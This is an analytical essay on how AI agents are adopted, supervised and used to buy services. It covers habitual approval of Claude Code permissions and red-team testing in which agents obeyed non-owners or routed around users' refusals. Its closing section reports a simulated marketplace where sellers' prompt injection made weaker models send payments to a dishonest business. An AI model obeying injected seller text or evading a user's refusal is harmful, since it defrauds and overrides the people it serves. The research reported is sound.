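Nobody has calibrated the model. There are no estimates of how many real tasks fall into each zone, and the curves in the paper's charts are illustrations. Some of its main results follow almost directly from how the equations are written:

- Agents eventually take over every task because the cost to automate is i divided by K, and K grows without limit.
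- Checking falls behind because its cost depends on people's experience and not on computing power. Tools that reveal mistakes sooner would reduce t, and if they improved as fast as the agents did, the gap wouldn't have to widen.
- Experience declines because the model assumes that people do less routine work as agents do more.
- Using AI to check AI makes things worse because the model gives it a large penalty for shared blind spots.

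The wage and the checking budget are also inputs, but in reality a shortage of experts would raise their pay and a few expensive failures would raise budgets. The paper only sketches the market in which firms choose to skip checks, and leaves the full treatment to a later version. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI 447* that he liked many of the ideas but suspected that the theory sections were there "for the performance of theory" and that AI had written parts of them.

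Some evidence is consistent with the model. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, which is what a missing junior loop would look like at first. But we can't yet tell from employment figures whether the next generation of experts will be worse at checking. They also point out that people first took up AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. That may be because checking was easy, or because AI did those things well.

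Only the point about incentives holds up against these doubts. A firm that keeps the gains from skipping a check and passes on most of the losses has a reason to skip it, whatever the shape of the cost curves. The human adoption bottleneck hinders the firm from acting on that incentive only as long as the firm can't deploy without people who look at the product.

### How often people let agents act alone

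The most detailed public record of how users treat this kind of check comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. By default, it originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. An Anthropic study published in February 2026 found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those with 750 or more used it over 40% of the time, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki.

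Growing trust is one explanation. The Greek Courier's 2026 repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, includes Anthropic's caveat that some people were changing a default they disliked as they got to know the product. Heavy users may also have wanted more automation from the start.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* interprets this as oversight changing form instead of disappearing. That's plausible, since people who have turned off step-by-step approvals can no longer stop an action by refusing it and have to interrupt instead. But people also interrupt because they've changed their minds or want a different style of code, and the rate doesn't show how many harmful actions they stopped.

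An interruption can also come too late. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that, among the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. A typical stretch of work lasted only about 45 seconds, so most users had plenty of chances to step in. But the few who left the agent running for most of an hour could discover a deleted file or a published password only afterward.

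### Approval by habit

If people approve requests without looking at them, removing the approval step loses less protection than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude Code's users were approving 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic had a product to promote, since the article explains why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

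The 97% approval rate is compatible with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99 in 100 were harmless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and swapped one permission request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

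The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on her own company's code, so ordinary users may do better. The decline during a session is also hard to interpret, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, the check missed more than four fifths of plainly dangerous commands, and real users would have to be several times as careful to make it a good one.

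Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handle files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had allowed actions without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them what they needed to know (a few involved both). For instance, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. The reports cover only problems, so they can't show how often approval works.

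People approved software permissions by habit long before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites 2012 research which found that few users read or understood these permissions when installing apps. Agents make approval harder because the information needed to judge an action may not be visible in the request. For example, a user asked to approve sending a file to a colleague may not know that the agent copied customer records into it ten steps earlier.

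*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions because of fatigue or deadlines rather than growing trust. It also notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal, so rejecting one command may not prevent what the user objected to.

People refuse more often when the question is easier to judge. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. They may have rejected many plans as inefficient rather than dangerous, but they had clearly read them. A few decisions about the whole job seem to get more thought than hundreds about single commands. Many products don't offer this kind of plan approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of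 21 proposed designs and five commercial agents, in which users often had to choose between repeatedly approving actions and trusting an automated review they couldn't inspect.

Mitchell and colleagues think the problem gets worse over time, because people who hand work to an agent stop practising the skills they need to supervise it. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. In studies they cite, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These studies show that even experts take shortcuts, but showing that they used to supervise better would take a study that follows the same people for years.

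### Do faults surface while few people depend on a product?

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch. Most of those people could use it without approval from a hospital committee or procurement panel. Slow adoption therefore can't have done much to expose faults in consumer chatbots before millions had access.

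However, surveys of light use suggest that few of those people depended on it, and people can usually ignore a wrong answer in a chat. Shallow use limited the damage while people learned what chatbots get wrong. An agent with access to a company's email or payments can do harm on its first day, so having few users gives less protection.

A few people can find serious faults quickly if they look for them. In *Agents of Chaos*, which Clark summarises, 20 researchers spent a couple of weeks trying to trick or break agents running on two recent models. The agents carried out requests from people who weren't their owners. One disabled its own email setup while trying to protect a secret, and two others exchanged messages for at least nine days because a user had told each to reply to the other. Two weeks of deliberate testing probably revealed more than months of ordinary use would have. The researchers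 also warned that users' protective habits may not develop as fast as the agents do.

Economists disagree about whether waiting reveals faults. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time. That society does best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* explains that if the technology turns out to be riskier than people thought, changing course is easier before many industries rely on it.

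Gans objects that some harms appear only in real use. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who have adopted the technology, so slow adoption delays the discovery. Whether slow adoption is better then depends largely on whether adopters can stop using the technology. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, has a 25% chance of also causing damage of 4, and people value outcomes in the second period at 0.9 times those in the first.

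If people can stop using the technology, everyone should adopt it at once. The first period breaks even on average, because a 25% chance of a harm of 4 cancels the benefit of 1. By the second period people know whether the technology is harmful, and they continue only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.675. If they can't stop, adopting at once is worth nothing on average, because they would have to live with any damage. It is then best for half to adopt, which is worth about 0.17, because this gives a 50% chance of finding the harm and limits how many people are stuck with it.

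A company can learn by using an agent that it mishandles refunds, but some effects appear only with time. Even heavy use in one week won't show how ten years of relying on the agent affects junior staff. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) include both kinds of learning in one model. They recommend a cap on how much a technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that, in their model, this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants.

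The human adoption bottleneck also slows the spread of AI, but not according to risk. It delayed an NHS tool whose suppliers had already met national safety rules, yet barely slowed a chatbot that anyone could open in a browser. It doesn't slow adoption further after bad news unless somebody tells the people who approve purchases. The bottleneck therefore provides some of the time that Acemoglu and Lensman argue for, but often where it is less needed.

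### What delay costs

Slow adoption also holds back uses of AI that protect people. If the NHS chest-scan tools find tumours that radiologists miss, some patients were diagnosed later than they could have been because their trusts were still waiting for the tools. Nobody can say how many without a study of the tools in daily use.

A tool meant to protect people may not help them. A hospital that put off buying Epic's sepsis tool lost some useful warnings but avoided its false alarms. The harm from delay therefore depends on how well a product works, which buyers don't know at the start. A trial in a few hospitals, with a count of what the tool catches and misses, takes less time than a full procurement and gives other hospitals more information.

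The automated check in Claude Code raises the same problem. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans but left it optional for large organisations, to give their administrators time to review the change. The check had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers. If it does nearly as well in ordinary work, staff are less protected during each week of review, because they are still approving commands themselves. If it does much worse, administrators can find that out during the review, but only if they test the check on their own systems rather than just reading Anthropic's results.

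## How much AI output do other AI agents already consume?

When Claude Code's automated check approves a command, a program acts on AI output that a programmer used to see first. Nobody counts how often programs act on AI output in this way across the economy. Companies do count the page requests, API calls, tokens and new databases that agents generate, but most of these counts also include simple programs that aren't agents, or work that a person later reads.

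### Why most bots are not agents

In June 2026 Cloudflare, which sees roughly a fifth of the world's web traffic, found that bots were requesting more web pages than people were. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that bots had passed people "for the first time in the Internet's history" because agentic traffic was growing so fast (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*). Wheatley's headline replaced "bots" with "agents". Banna did the same a week later in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, a post on the payments company Stripe's blog.

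The 57.5% that PitchBook cites is Cloudflare's figure for late June. Besides search crawlers, it covers monitors that check whether a site is working, programs that try stolen passwords, and crawlers that collect text to train AI models, none of which has a user waiting for a result.

This probably wasn't the first time bots had generated more web traffic than people. According to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025* (2025), non-AI bots made about half of the page requests on Cloudflare's network that year, more than people did, while AI bots averaged 4.2%. Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) reports that the security company Thales dates the crossover to 2023 and puts bots at 53% of traffic in 2026. But Thales measures traffic to the sites and applications it defends, where bots are concentrated, according to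 *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026).

The share also depends on which requests are counted. To show one page, a person's browser downloads the page and then many images and scripts, while a simple crawler may download only the page. Bots' share therefore looks largest when only page requests are counted. The last row of the table comes from *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* by Packer (2026), who runs a service that detects bots and agents.

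| Traffic | Period | Bots' share | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests (Cloudflare) | July to September 2026 | 35.5% | Not separated |
| Requests for web pages (Cloudflare) | November 2026 | Over 60% | Not separated |
| Requests for JSON, a format in which programs exchange data (Cloudflare) | November 2026 | 39% | Not separated |
| Visitors with a full browser (Packer) | 30 days to 28 November 2026 | 44% | 0.2% |

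Packer counts as agents only AI assistants that open a site in a real browser and can click, fill in forms and buy things for a user. Among 9.8 million visitors, one in 500 was an agent, or about one in 300 excluding bots. Packer sells agent detection and so presumably had a reason to prefer a higher figure. But the sample covers only a few dozen customers, who may have signed up because they already had problems with bots. The count also misses some agents, since Osmonbekov notes that browser agents that imitate people often get past the usual filters.

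When someone asks a chatbot a question, it may fetch the text of a few pages and summarise them, which many assistants do without opening a browser. Cloudflare labels this "user action", and it made up 3.7% of AI crawling between July and September, against 47.6% for training. Most of the rest was search indexing or had a mixed purpose. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports data from the company 51Degrees. Applying Cloudflare's 3.7% to that 13% would put user action at about 0.5% of web traffic, though the two companies see different sites.

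That estimate may be too low. In September, Claude's page fetcher alone made 5.7% of requests from all bots whose identity Cloudflare had verified, which should be a larger group than AI crawlers. The purpose labels therefore seem to miss some of the fetching that agents do for people. But some requests don't lead to consumption. Websites refused 37.3% of crawlers' requests in the third quarter, up from 14.4% a year earlier, and those requests still count as traffic.

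These shares can be small even when agent traffic is growing fast. HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, reported that agentic traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, or nearly 80-fold. If agents had made one visit in 100,000 before that growth, they would still have made fewer than one in 1,000 after it. In the same data, crawlers collecting training text made up 67.5% of AI traffic.

Microsoft's analytics service Clarity found 88% growth in agent sessions over three weeks. Its sample had 5.2 million sessions, but Packer calculates that they were spread over 230,511 sites, so the average site had less than one a day. A quarter of the sessions reached a checkout page and a fifth submitted a form. In Clarity's sessions, as in Packer's, people sent an agent to do something for them, but the data doesn't show whether the person saw the checkout page before the agent paid.

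API and token records give a closer measure of how much AI output agents consume than even a perfect count of agents on the web would. An agent that reads a newspaper article, for example, is probably reading something a person wrote.

### Agents that build software

Banna reports that agents make 70% of the API resource requests sent through Stripe's command-line tool. Agent traffic to Stripe's documentation grew more than tenfold in 2025 and makes up nearly 40% of the total.

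The 70% covers one tool for developers, not Stripe's whole business. A shop's website doesn't need that tool to charge a customer's card. In a typical case, a programmer probably asks a coding agent to add payments to a product, the agent makes many calls, and the programmer checks whether the result works. Banna adds that agents still struggle to set up accounts and manage credentials, the problem that the product in the post is meant to solve.

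PitchBook gives a similar figure for Checkly, a software monitoring company, where agents are half the users of the command-line tool. Some of PitchBook's other signals are weaker evidence of how much agents consume. Salesforce handled almost a trillion API calls in one quarter, but that total includes calls from ordinary business software. PitchBook also found 12,594 public servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, up from 9,652 less than a month earlier. That count measures supply, because it includes a server even if no agent ever calls it.

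Databricks reported that by October 2025 agents were creating 80% of the databases on Neon, a service it owns. An agent building an app can create a new database for every attempt and abandon most of them, so the figure is weak evidence of how much stored data anyone depends on. It is also compatible with Databricks' finding that few firms run agents at scale, because a handful of app-building services can create most of the databases, for users who may never know their apps have one.

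### Agents reread far more than they write

Agents account for far more tokens than people do on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of tokens in November 2026 to agents, up from 19% in December 2025. Weekly volume also grew, from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026.

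OpenRouter infers agent use from the activity of API keys, the codes that identify a customer's program. Each month it labels every key as agentic, human or mixed. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) lists the signals it uses, which include how often a key calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly its requests follow one another. These signals reveal machine-like behaviour, but they don't show whether a person asked for the work or read the result. A programmer's coding assistant and a bot that nobody has looked at for a month could get the same label.

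Token counts also overstate the amount of work, because an agent resends its whole history to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files. At each step, the model writes 200 tokens and a tool returns 800, and all 1,000 are added to the history.

| Tokens | Job of 20 steps | Job of 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Read for the first time | 29,000 | 49,000 |
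| Reread | 361,000 | 1,131,000 |
| Written by the model | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Total | 394,000 | 1,188,000 |

Doubling the number of steps triples the number of tokens used. In the shorter job, rereading accounts for 92% of tokens and the model's own writing for 1%. Real usage is similar. In September, cached prompts made up just under 90% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, up from about 60% in January. Output, including the model's reasoning, made up around 1% of agents' tokens, compared with around 12% of people's.

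In late September, agentic keys used about seven times as many tokens as human keys, but those percentages imply that models still wrote more for people. For every 100 tokens on human keys, about 12 were output, while agentic keys used about 700, of which about 7 were output. The calculation is rough because it leaves out the mixed keys, and because the two amounts would be equal if output made up 1.7% of agentic tokens instead of 1%. Agents may also have overtaken people since September.

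AI already consumes AI output on a huge scale if we count agents rereading their own earlier output. Most of the consumption seems to be this rereading within a single job, and a person may well be waiting for the result.

The best available figure for output that goes to software first comes from SaaStr's *Agents Just Passed Humans in Token Usage*, which draws on a talk by OpenRouter's chief operating officer. For one family of leading models, 46% of responses ended in a tool call, which is an instruction for a program instead of an answer for a person. This doesn't show how much output goes to other AI systems, because the program may be a search engine, a calculator or a file editor.

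### How far OpenRouter's data generalise

SaaStr reports that OpenRouter handled roughly 1% of the world's AI processing when its volume was about 28 trillion tokens a week. SaaStr treats the data as a fair proxy for global trends because half the volume came from the United States and half from elsewhere, but that split doesn't make OpenRouter's users representative. OpenRouter appeals to developers who want to switch between models, and its data leaves out people who type into ChatGPT and banks that buy directly from a model's developer.

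OpenRouter is a modest sample even among API services. It handled just over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to a16z's *State of AI*, while OpenAI's API averaged 8.6 trillion a day in October of that year. People's share of tokens is surely higher where ordinary chatbot use is included, as it was among the individual accounts in Johnston and colleagues' comparison of Codex and ChatGPT.

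Growth on one platform can also come from new customers who were already running agents elsewhere. Google's own total is much larger, at 3.2 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, up from 9.7 trillion two years earlier. PitchBook argues that human use alone can't explain growth this large. That is plausible, but the total doesn't separate agents from people, and Google has also added AI to products that billions of people already used, such as search.

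Spending on OpenRouter has grown much more slowly than token use. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid token use rose 44-fold, while spending rose 7.6-fold and the average price of a token fell by 83%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). In the latest four-week comparison, paid token use rose 39% and spending hardly changed. Customers may be getting more work done with the extra tokens, or their agents may be rereading the same files at a lower price per token.

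### What Anthropic's customers hand over

Unlike OpenRouter's labels, Anthropic's classify what happens in each exchange. An exchange counts as automation if Claude does the task with little input from the user, and as augmentation if the two work on it together. In September 2025 Anthropic found that 77% of businesses' API use was automation, compared with about 50% of use in its chat product. People may still read automated output, such as a support reply that goes straight to a customer or a draft that an employee checks, so the 77% doesn't measure how much output nobody reads.

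In February 2026 the API's automation share fell sharply. Anthropic reported the fall without explaining it, but noted in the same study that Claude Code had become a large part of the API sample. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task. Anthropic mentions this to explain why API use had not become more concentrated in a few tasks.

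The same change could lower the automation share without any business automating less. Suppose a sample has 100 calls from business software, 77 of them automated. Coding agents then add 100 calls, and the classifier labels 50 of those as automated. The share falls to 127 out of 200, or 64%, although the first 100 calls have not changed. Splitting a job into many calls makes this effect stronger, because an afternoon of coding can add hundreds of calls while a support reply adds one. A call from the middle of a job may also be hard to classify, since the classifier receives only a fragment and a tool's reply can look like a turn in a conversation.

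So the fall is poor evidence that businesses took work back from AI, and the earlier 77% was not a good estimate of unattended work. A better measure would cover whole jobs and weight each by its cost or consequences. Some kinds of automated work were clearly spreading. Sales outreach, such as researching possible customers and drafting emails to them, and trading-related work each at least doubled their share of API use in the three months to February.

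In a June 2026 report, Anthropic found that the median conversation producing a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, its product for office tasks, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt.

Some of that difference could come from the users, since someone who writes a blog post with a coding tool is probably comfortable with automation and may have prepared detailed instructions. The choice of model explains only part of it. Claude Code sessions use Anthropic's most capable models much more often, but even among sessions on Sonnet, a mid-range model, Claude's autonomy was 0.26 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale, compared with 0.37 points higher across all sessions.

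A single prompt removes 12 chances to steer the work, but the writer may still read the finished post carefully before publishing it. Or the session may be one of 50 that a script started overnight, with the posts going straight onto a website. Anthropic's count would be the same in both cases.

### Do people still set the pace?

Anthropic's traffic follows the human week, which would be unlikely if agents mostly worked for each other. Personal use rises from about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Anthropic finds a similar pattern in Claude Code and the API, though personal use is lower in both. Programmers also debug APIs less at weekends and design more games and AI agents.

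This is decent evidence that people still start much of the work, but it would be stronger if it measured volume, because a share can change at weekends even if most traffic never stops. For example, an API might receive 700 calls an hour from scheduled jobs, day and night, none of them personal. If people add 300 calls an hour on weekdays, 60 of them personal, and 200 at weekends, 100 of them personal, then personal use rises from 6% of all calls on weekdays to 11% at weekends, even though machines make most of the calls throughout the week.

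A cycle in volume wouldn't prove that people are supervising, either. A shop's support agent is busiest when customers are awake, even if no employee reads its replies. Tax questions also follow human demand. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, they were eight times as common in Claude conversations as on an average day in May.

Daily and weekly cycles can show that people set the timing of requests, but not how much happens after each request or who checks it. Comparing the number of API calls in the middle of a Sunday night with the number on a Tuesday morning would give a rough upper limit on how much work runs without anyone around to start it. Anthropic has published hourly patterns for chat and Cowork, such as people asking for recipes at 6 p.m., but its API figures are less detailed. A company with global customers would also have to sort the calls by local time, because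 night falls at different times for different customers.

### How much work flows through agents?

PitchBook estimates that agents handle about 1% of the work AI could affect, which makes their role look much smaller than token counts do. PitchBook starts from $1.4 trillion of annual software spending and a $50 trillion market for knowledge work, and judges that AI could affect about $20 trillion of that. One percent is $200 billion a year. Both the $20 trillion and the 1% are analysts' estimates, so the result could easily be several times too high or too low.

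PitchBook also cites a lower estimate from Forsy, a startup that builds technology for agents, that agents add $36 billion a year in value after subtracting their running costs and overlaps with people and software. This doesn't conflict with the higher figure, because it measures something narrower than all the work passing through agents. Forsy starts with the size of a country's economy and multiplies it by four fractions: the share of work that is digital, the share of that work agents can do, the share of that they already do, and the share of the resulting value attributable to them. If each fraction were 50% too high, the estimate would be about five times too high.

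Neither estimate measures how much of the work goes unread. PitchBook's scores for 40 agent products are more useful for that, though they come from the analysts' reading of product documents, demonstrations and case studies. The products averaged 3.2 out of 5 for autonomy. At level 3, an agent pursues a goal across several tools but needs a person's approval for important actions. At level 4, it runs for long periods while people mainly watch for exceptions. Most products were therefore close to the arrangement in which a person's agent makes many calls and the person checks the result.

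There is even less evidence of agents consuming other agents' output without anyone reading it. PitchBook describes a building's agent that buys air-quality readings and an agent that hires a drone to inspect equipment, but it presents these as conceptual examples and acknowledges that many such exchanges don't exist yet. In its more realistic example, an agent that needs a dataset of shopping transactions finds a seller and tests a free sample through a public API. The full dataset requires an account, a key and a payment, so the agent has to stop and ask a person.

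## How do agents buy services, and how well do they choose?

Since late 2024, technology and payments companies have published several standards that help software get past obstacles like the ones that stopped PitchBook's dataset-buying agent. Some remove the person from the purchase, while others require the person to decide earlier.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent for a website that shows live exchange rates. The agent can write the pages, but it has to buy the rates from somebody.

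An agent starts by looking for a seller. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a seller's server send the agent a list of its tools and describe each one. The programmer usually chooses which servers the agent can connect to, so finding a seller still depends partly on a person. Stripe Projects covers more of the purchase by letting an agent sign up for, buy and connect services without leaving the coding tool. It had 32 providers when Stripe (2026) opened it to everyone.

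The agent's language model then has to compare the offers, mostly using the sellers' own descriptions. Ratings from other buyers could help, but the public ones are poor. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a page from a little-known tracking service, reports that ten addresses wrote 38% of the 817,827 agent ratings the service has collected, and that about 89% of the rated agents have only one rater.

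Next the agent needs authority to spend. With Stripe's Link wallet, it gets a single-use card for each task and the person approves every payment. With Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), the person gives approval earlier by signing a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may do, under what conditions and within what limits. With x402, a payment standard that the crypto company Coinbase introduced in May 2025, a developer typically puts money in the agent's wallet and lets the agent spend up to the balance without further approval.

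CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* calculates that each manual confirmation costs 3 to 10 cents if a person's time is worth $25 an hour. That is about 4 to 14 seconds of attention. Confirming a one-cent request for exchange rates therefore costs more than the request itself, while confirming a $200 order adds little to its cost. In the same few seconds, a programmer could approve a $10 budget for a thousand one-cent requests. When payments are this small, it makes sense to stop approving each purchase but keep a spending limit.

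To pay through x402, the agent asks the seller's server for the rates. The server replies with a price and the code 402, which the web's designers reserved in the 1990s for "Payment Required". The agent repeats its request with a signed payment authorisation. Another program, the facilitator, checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) notes that no person reviews the payment between signature and settlement.

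An assistant could use the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe to help a user buy shoes. The protocol connects the assistant to a shop's checkout, so the user can complete the purchase within the conversation.

Finally, the agent receives the exchange rates and puts them on the website. The payment record shows that money moved, but not that the rates were right. One form of checkout on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, does record refunds, and in August 2026 buyers got refunds on about 4 in every 10,000 payments. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) takes this as a sign that buyers are happy to keep what they bought, but it could also mean that few of them checked it.

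### How much software pays other software

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes two kinds of agent purchase. In one, an agent shops for a person and pays typical consumer amounts, usually by card. In the other, software pays other software, often less than a dollar for an API call or computing time. The second kind is easier to count because x402 payments are public, but the counts vary greatly.

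| Who counted | Period | Payments | Value | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | All payments on five blockchains that use x402's signing method |
| Bitquery | August 2026 | Not given | $317 million | The same, without one contract that moves money between blockchains |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Payments through known x402 facilitators on three blockchains |
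| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Not given | $25.6 million | The same, without self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | Not given | $0.15 million to $1.9 million | Only buyers that behave like AI agents |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | x402 payments, without identified tests and artificial trades |

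Most of the $2.59 billion came from people moving their own money between blockchains, not from agents. These transfers use the same signing method, and a single contract for them received 88% of the total.

Even genuine x402 payments may not come from AI, because a simple scheduled script leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge therefore used two tests to identify likely agents. The looser one accepts any buyer whose payments average under a dollar and vary in size. The stricter one also requires that the pattern last for months and that the buyer either pay several sellers or appear in a public registry of agents. The tests put agents' share of the screened payments between 0.6% and 7.5%. Hodge admits the true share could be higher, since an agent that always buys one service at one price would look like a script.

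The number of payments is also a poor guide to how many buyers there are. Bitquery found a wallet on Base that had paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days, or about three times a second. On another blockchain, Polygon, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. Together, these payments made up 83% of those that Bitquery attributed to agents. The rest came to about 2.2 million a month, spread over thousands of buyers and sellers.

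Those loops make the latest growth figures hard to interpret. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, the analytics firm Chainalysis counted a total of more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 by mid-2025. Bitquery's one busy wallet could account for almost a tenth of that total. Chainalysis also found that the median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes. This is better evidence that developers now fund wallets for immediate use, though testers would do the same.

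Some of the trade is artificial. The data firm Artemis estimates that in about half of x402 transactions, a wallet buys from itself or the money returns to the buyer, according to Forkast. Four Pillars (2026), also using Artemis data, reports that the artificial share fell from around 90% early on to between 20% and 30%. The two figures may cover different months. CryptoSlate reports that x402's volume, adjusted for such activity, fell 77% from its November 2025 peak of $5.15 million, even as the number of payments recovered.

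The seller in most of these purchases may be an ordinary data service. Sales between agents seem to be rarer. ASPERN counts 413,569 jobs between agents on Base and $1.0 million settled between agents since its records began.

### How much agents buy for people

Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that shopping agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network in the five days from Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. It counts orders that an agent placed itself, from finding the product to paying for it. Forter, which sells fraud prevention to online shops, doesn't publish the number of orders, so the 2025 number may have been tiny.

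The growth Forter reports almost certainly started from a very small base. Agents placed about one Black Friday order in 6,150, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). If Forter's growth rate applied to the same orders, agents would have placed roughly one in a million the year before. In *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the head of Accenture Song, a marketing consultancy, puts agents at less than 1% of American purchases on Black Friday and Cyber Monday and thinks they could reach 10% next year. To reach 10% from Manic's figure, their share would have to grow more than 600-fold.

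AI influenced far more purchases than agents made themselves. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) found that visits from AI services to American shopping sites rose 91% in a year, and that these visitors were 72% more likely to buy than others. But Adobe counts people who clicked a link in a chatbot or AI browser, so a person still made the final choice.

Agents may spend more in American online shops in one day than they have spent in total through x402. Americans spent $13.1 billion online on Black Friday. At Manic's ratio of one agent order in every 6,150, and at the average order size, agents would account for about $2 million of that. Hodge's upper estimate for agents' purchases through x402 is $1.9 million over about 16 months. The comparison is rough because Manic's ratio may not hold for all American shops.

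Most shopping agents don't use the new payment protocols. In the week of 7 September, 85% of the agent orders on Forter's network went through a protocol. By the week of 23 November, only 20% did, and the rest came from agents that opened the shop's own pages, filled in the forms and paid, as a person would. Meta released its Muse agent in September, and Muse placed more than half of the agent orders in the latest week of Forter's data. An agent that orders through a shop's own pages can buy from it even if the shop has done nothing to prepare for agents or doesn't want their orders.

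### Do agents compare offers?

At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market with agents on both sides. Each customer's agent has a request, such as a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives proposals and pays for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, and there is a second market for building contractors. The score for each purchase is

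utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Value is twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, their value is $22, so an agent that pays $10 for them scores 12 at a suitable restaurant and −10 at one without live music.

The leading models chose fairly well. Even with a basic search tool, they did better than a buyer who always chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and never asked about seating or music, so asking questions helped. Given the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

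Agents made worse purchases when they had more options. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, total utility fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many appeared in the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its purchases.

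Bansal and colleagues attribute part of this to agents' habit of taking the first offer. When three proposals arrived one after another, agents chose the first between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. They describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest seller, although for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was about 4.5-fold (60% against 13.3%). If the three businesses were identical, as they were in a companion test of search order, taking the first proposal did the customer no harm. In a real market, where offers differ, this habit would reward sellers for replying quickly instead of charging less.

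A marketplace could avoid the problem without a better model, by holding every proposal until a deadline and delivering them together in random order.

### Can sellers' wording sway them?

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards, made up reviews or falsely warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, text disguised as an instruction to the agent, such as an order to always choose that restaurant.

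Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all attempts at manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the strongest prompt injection worked on Gemini in some cases. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did badly, and prompt injection often got them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

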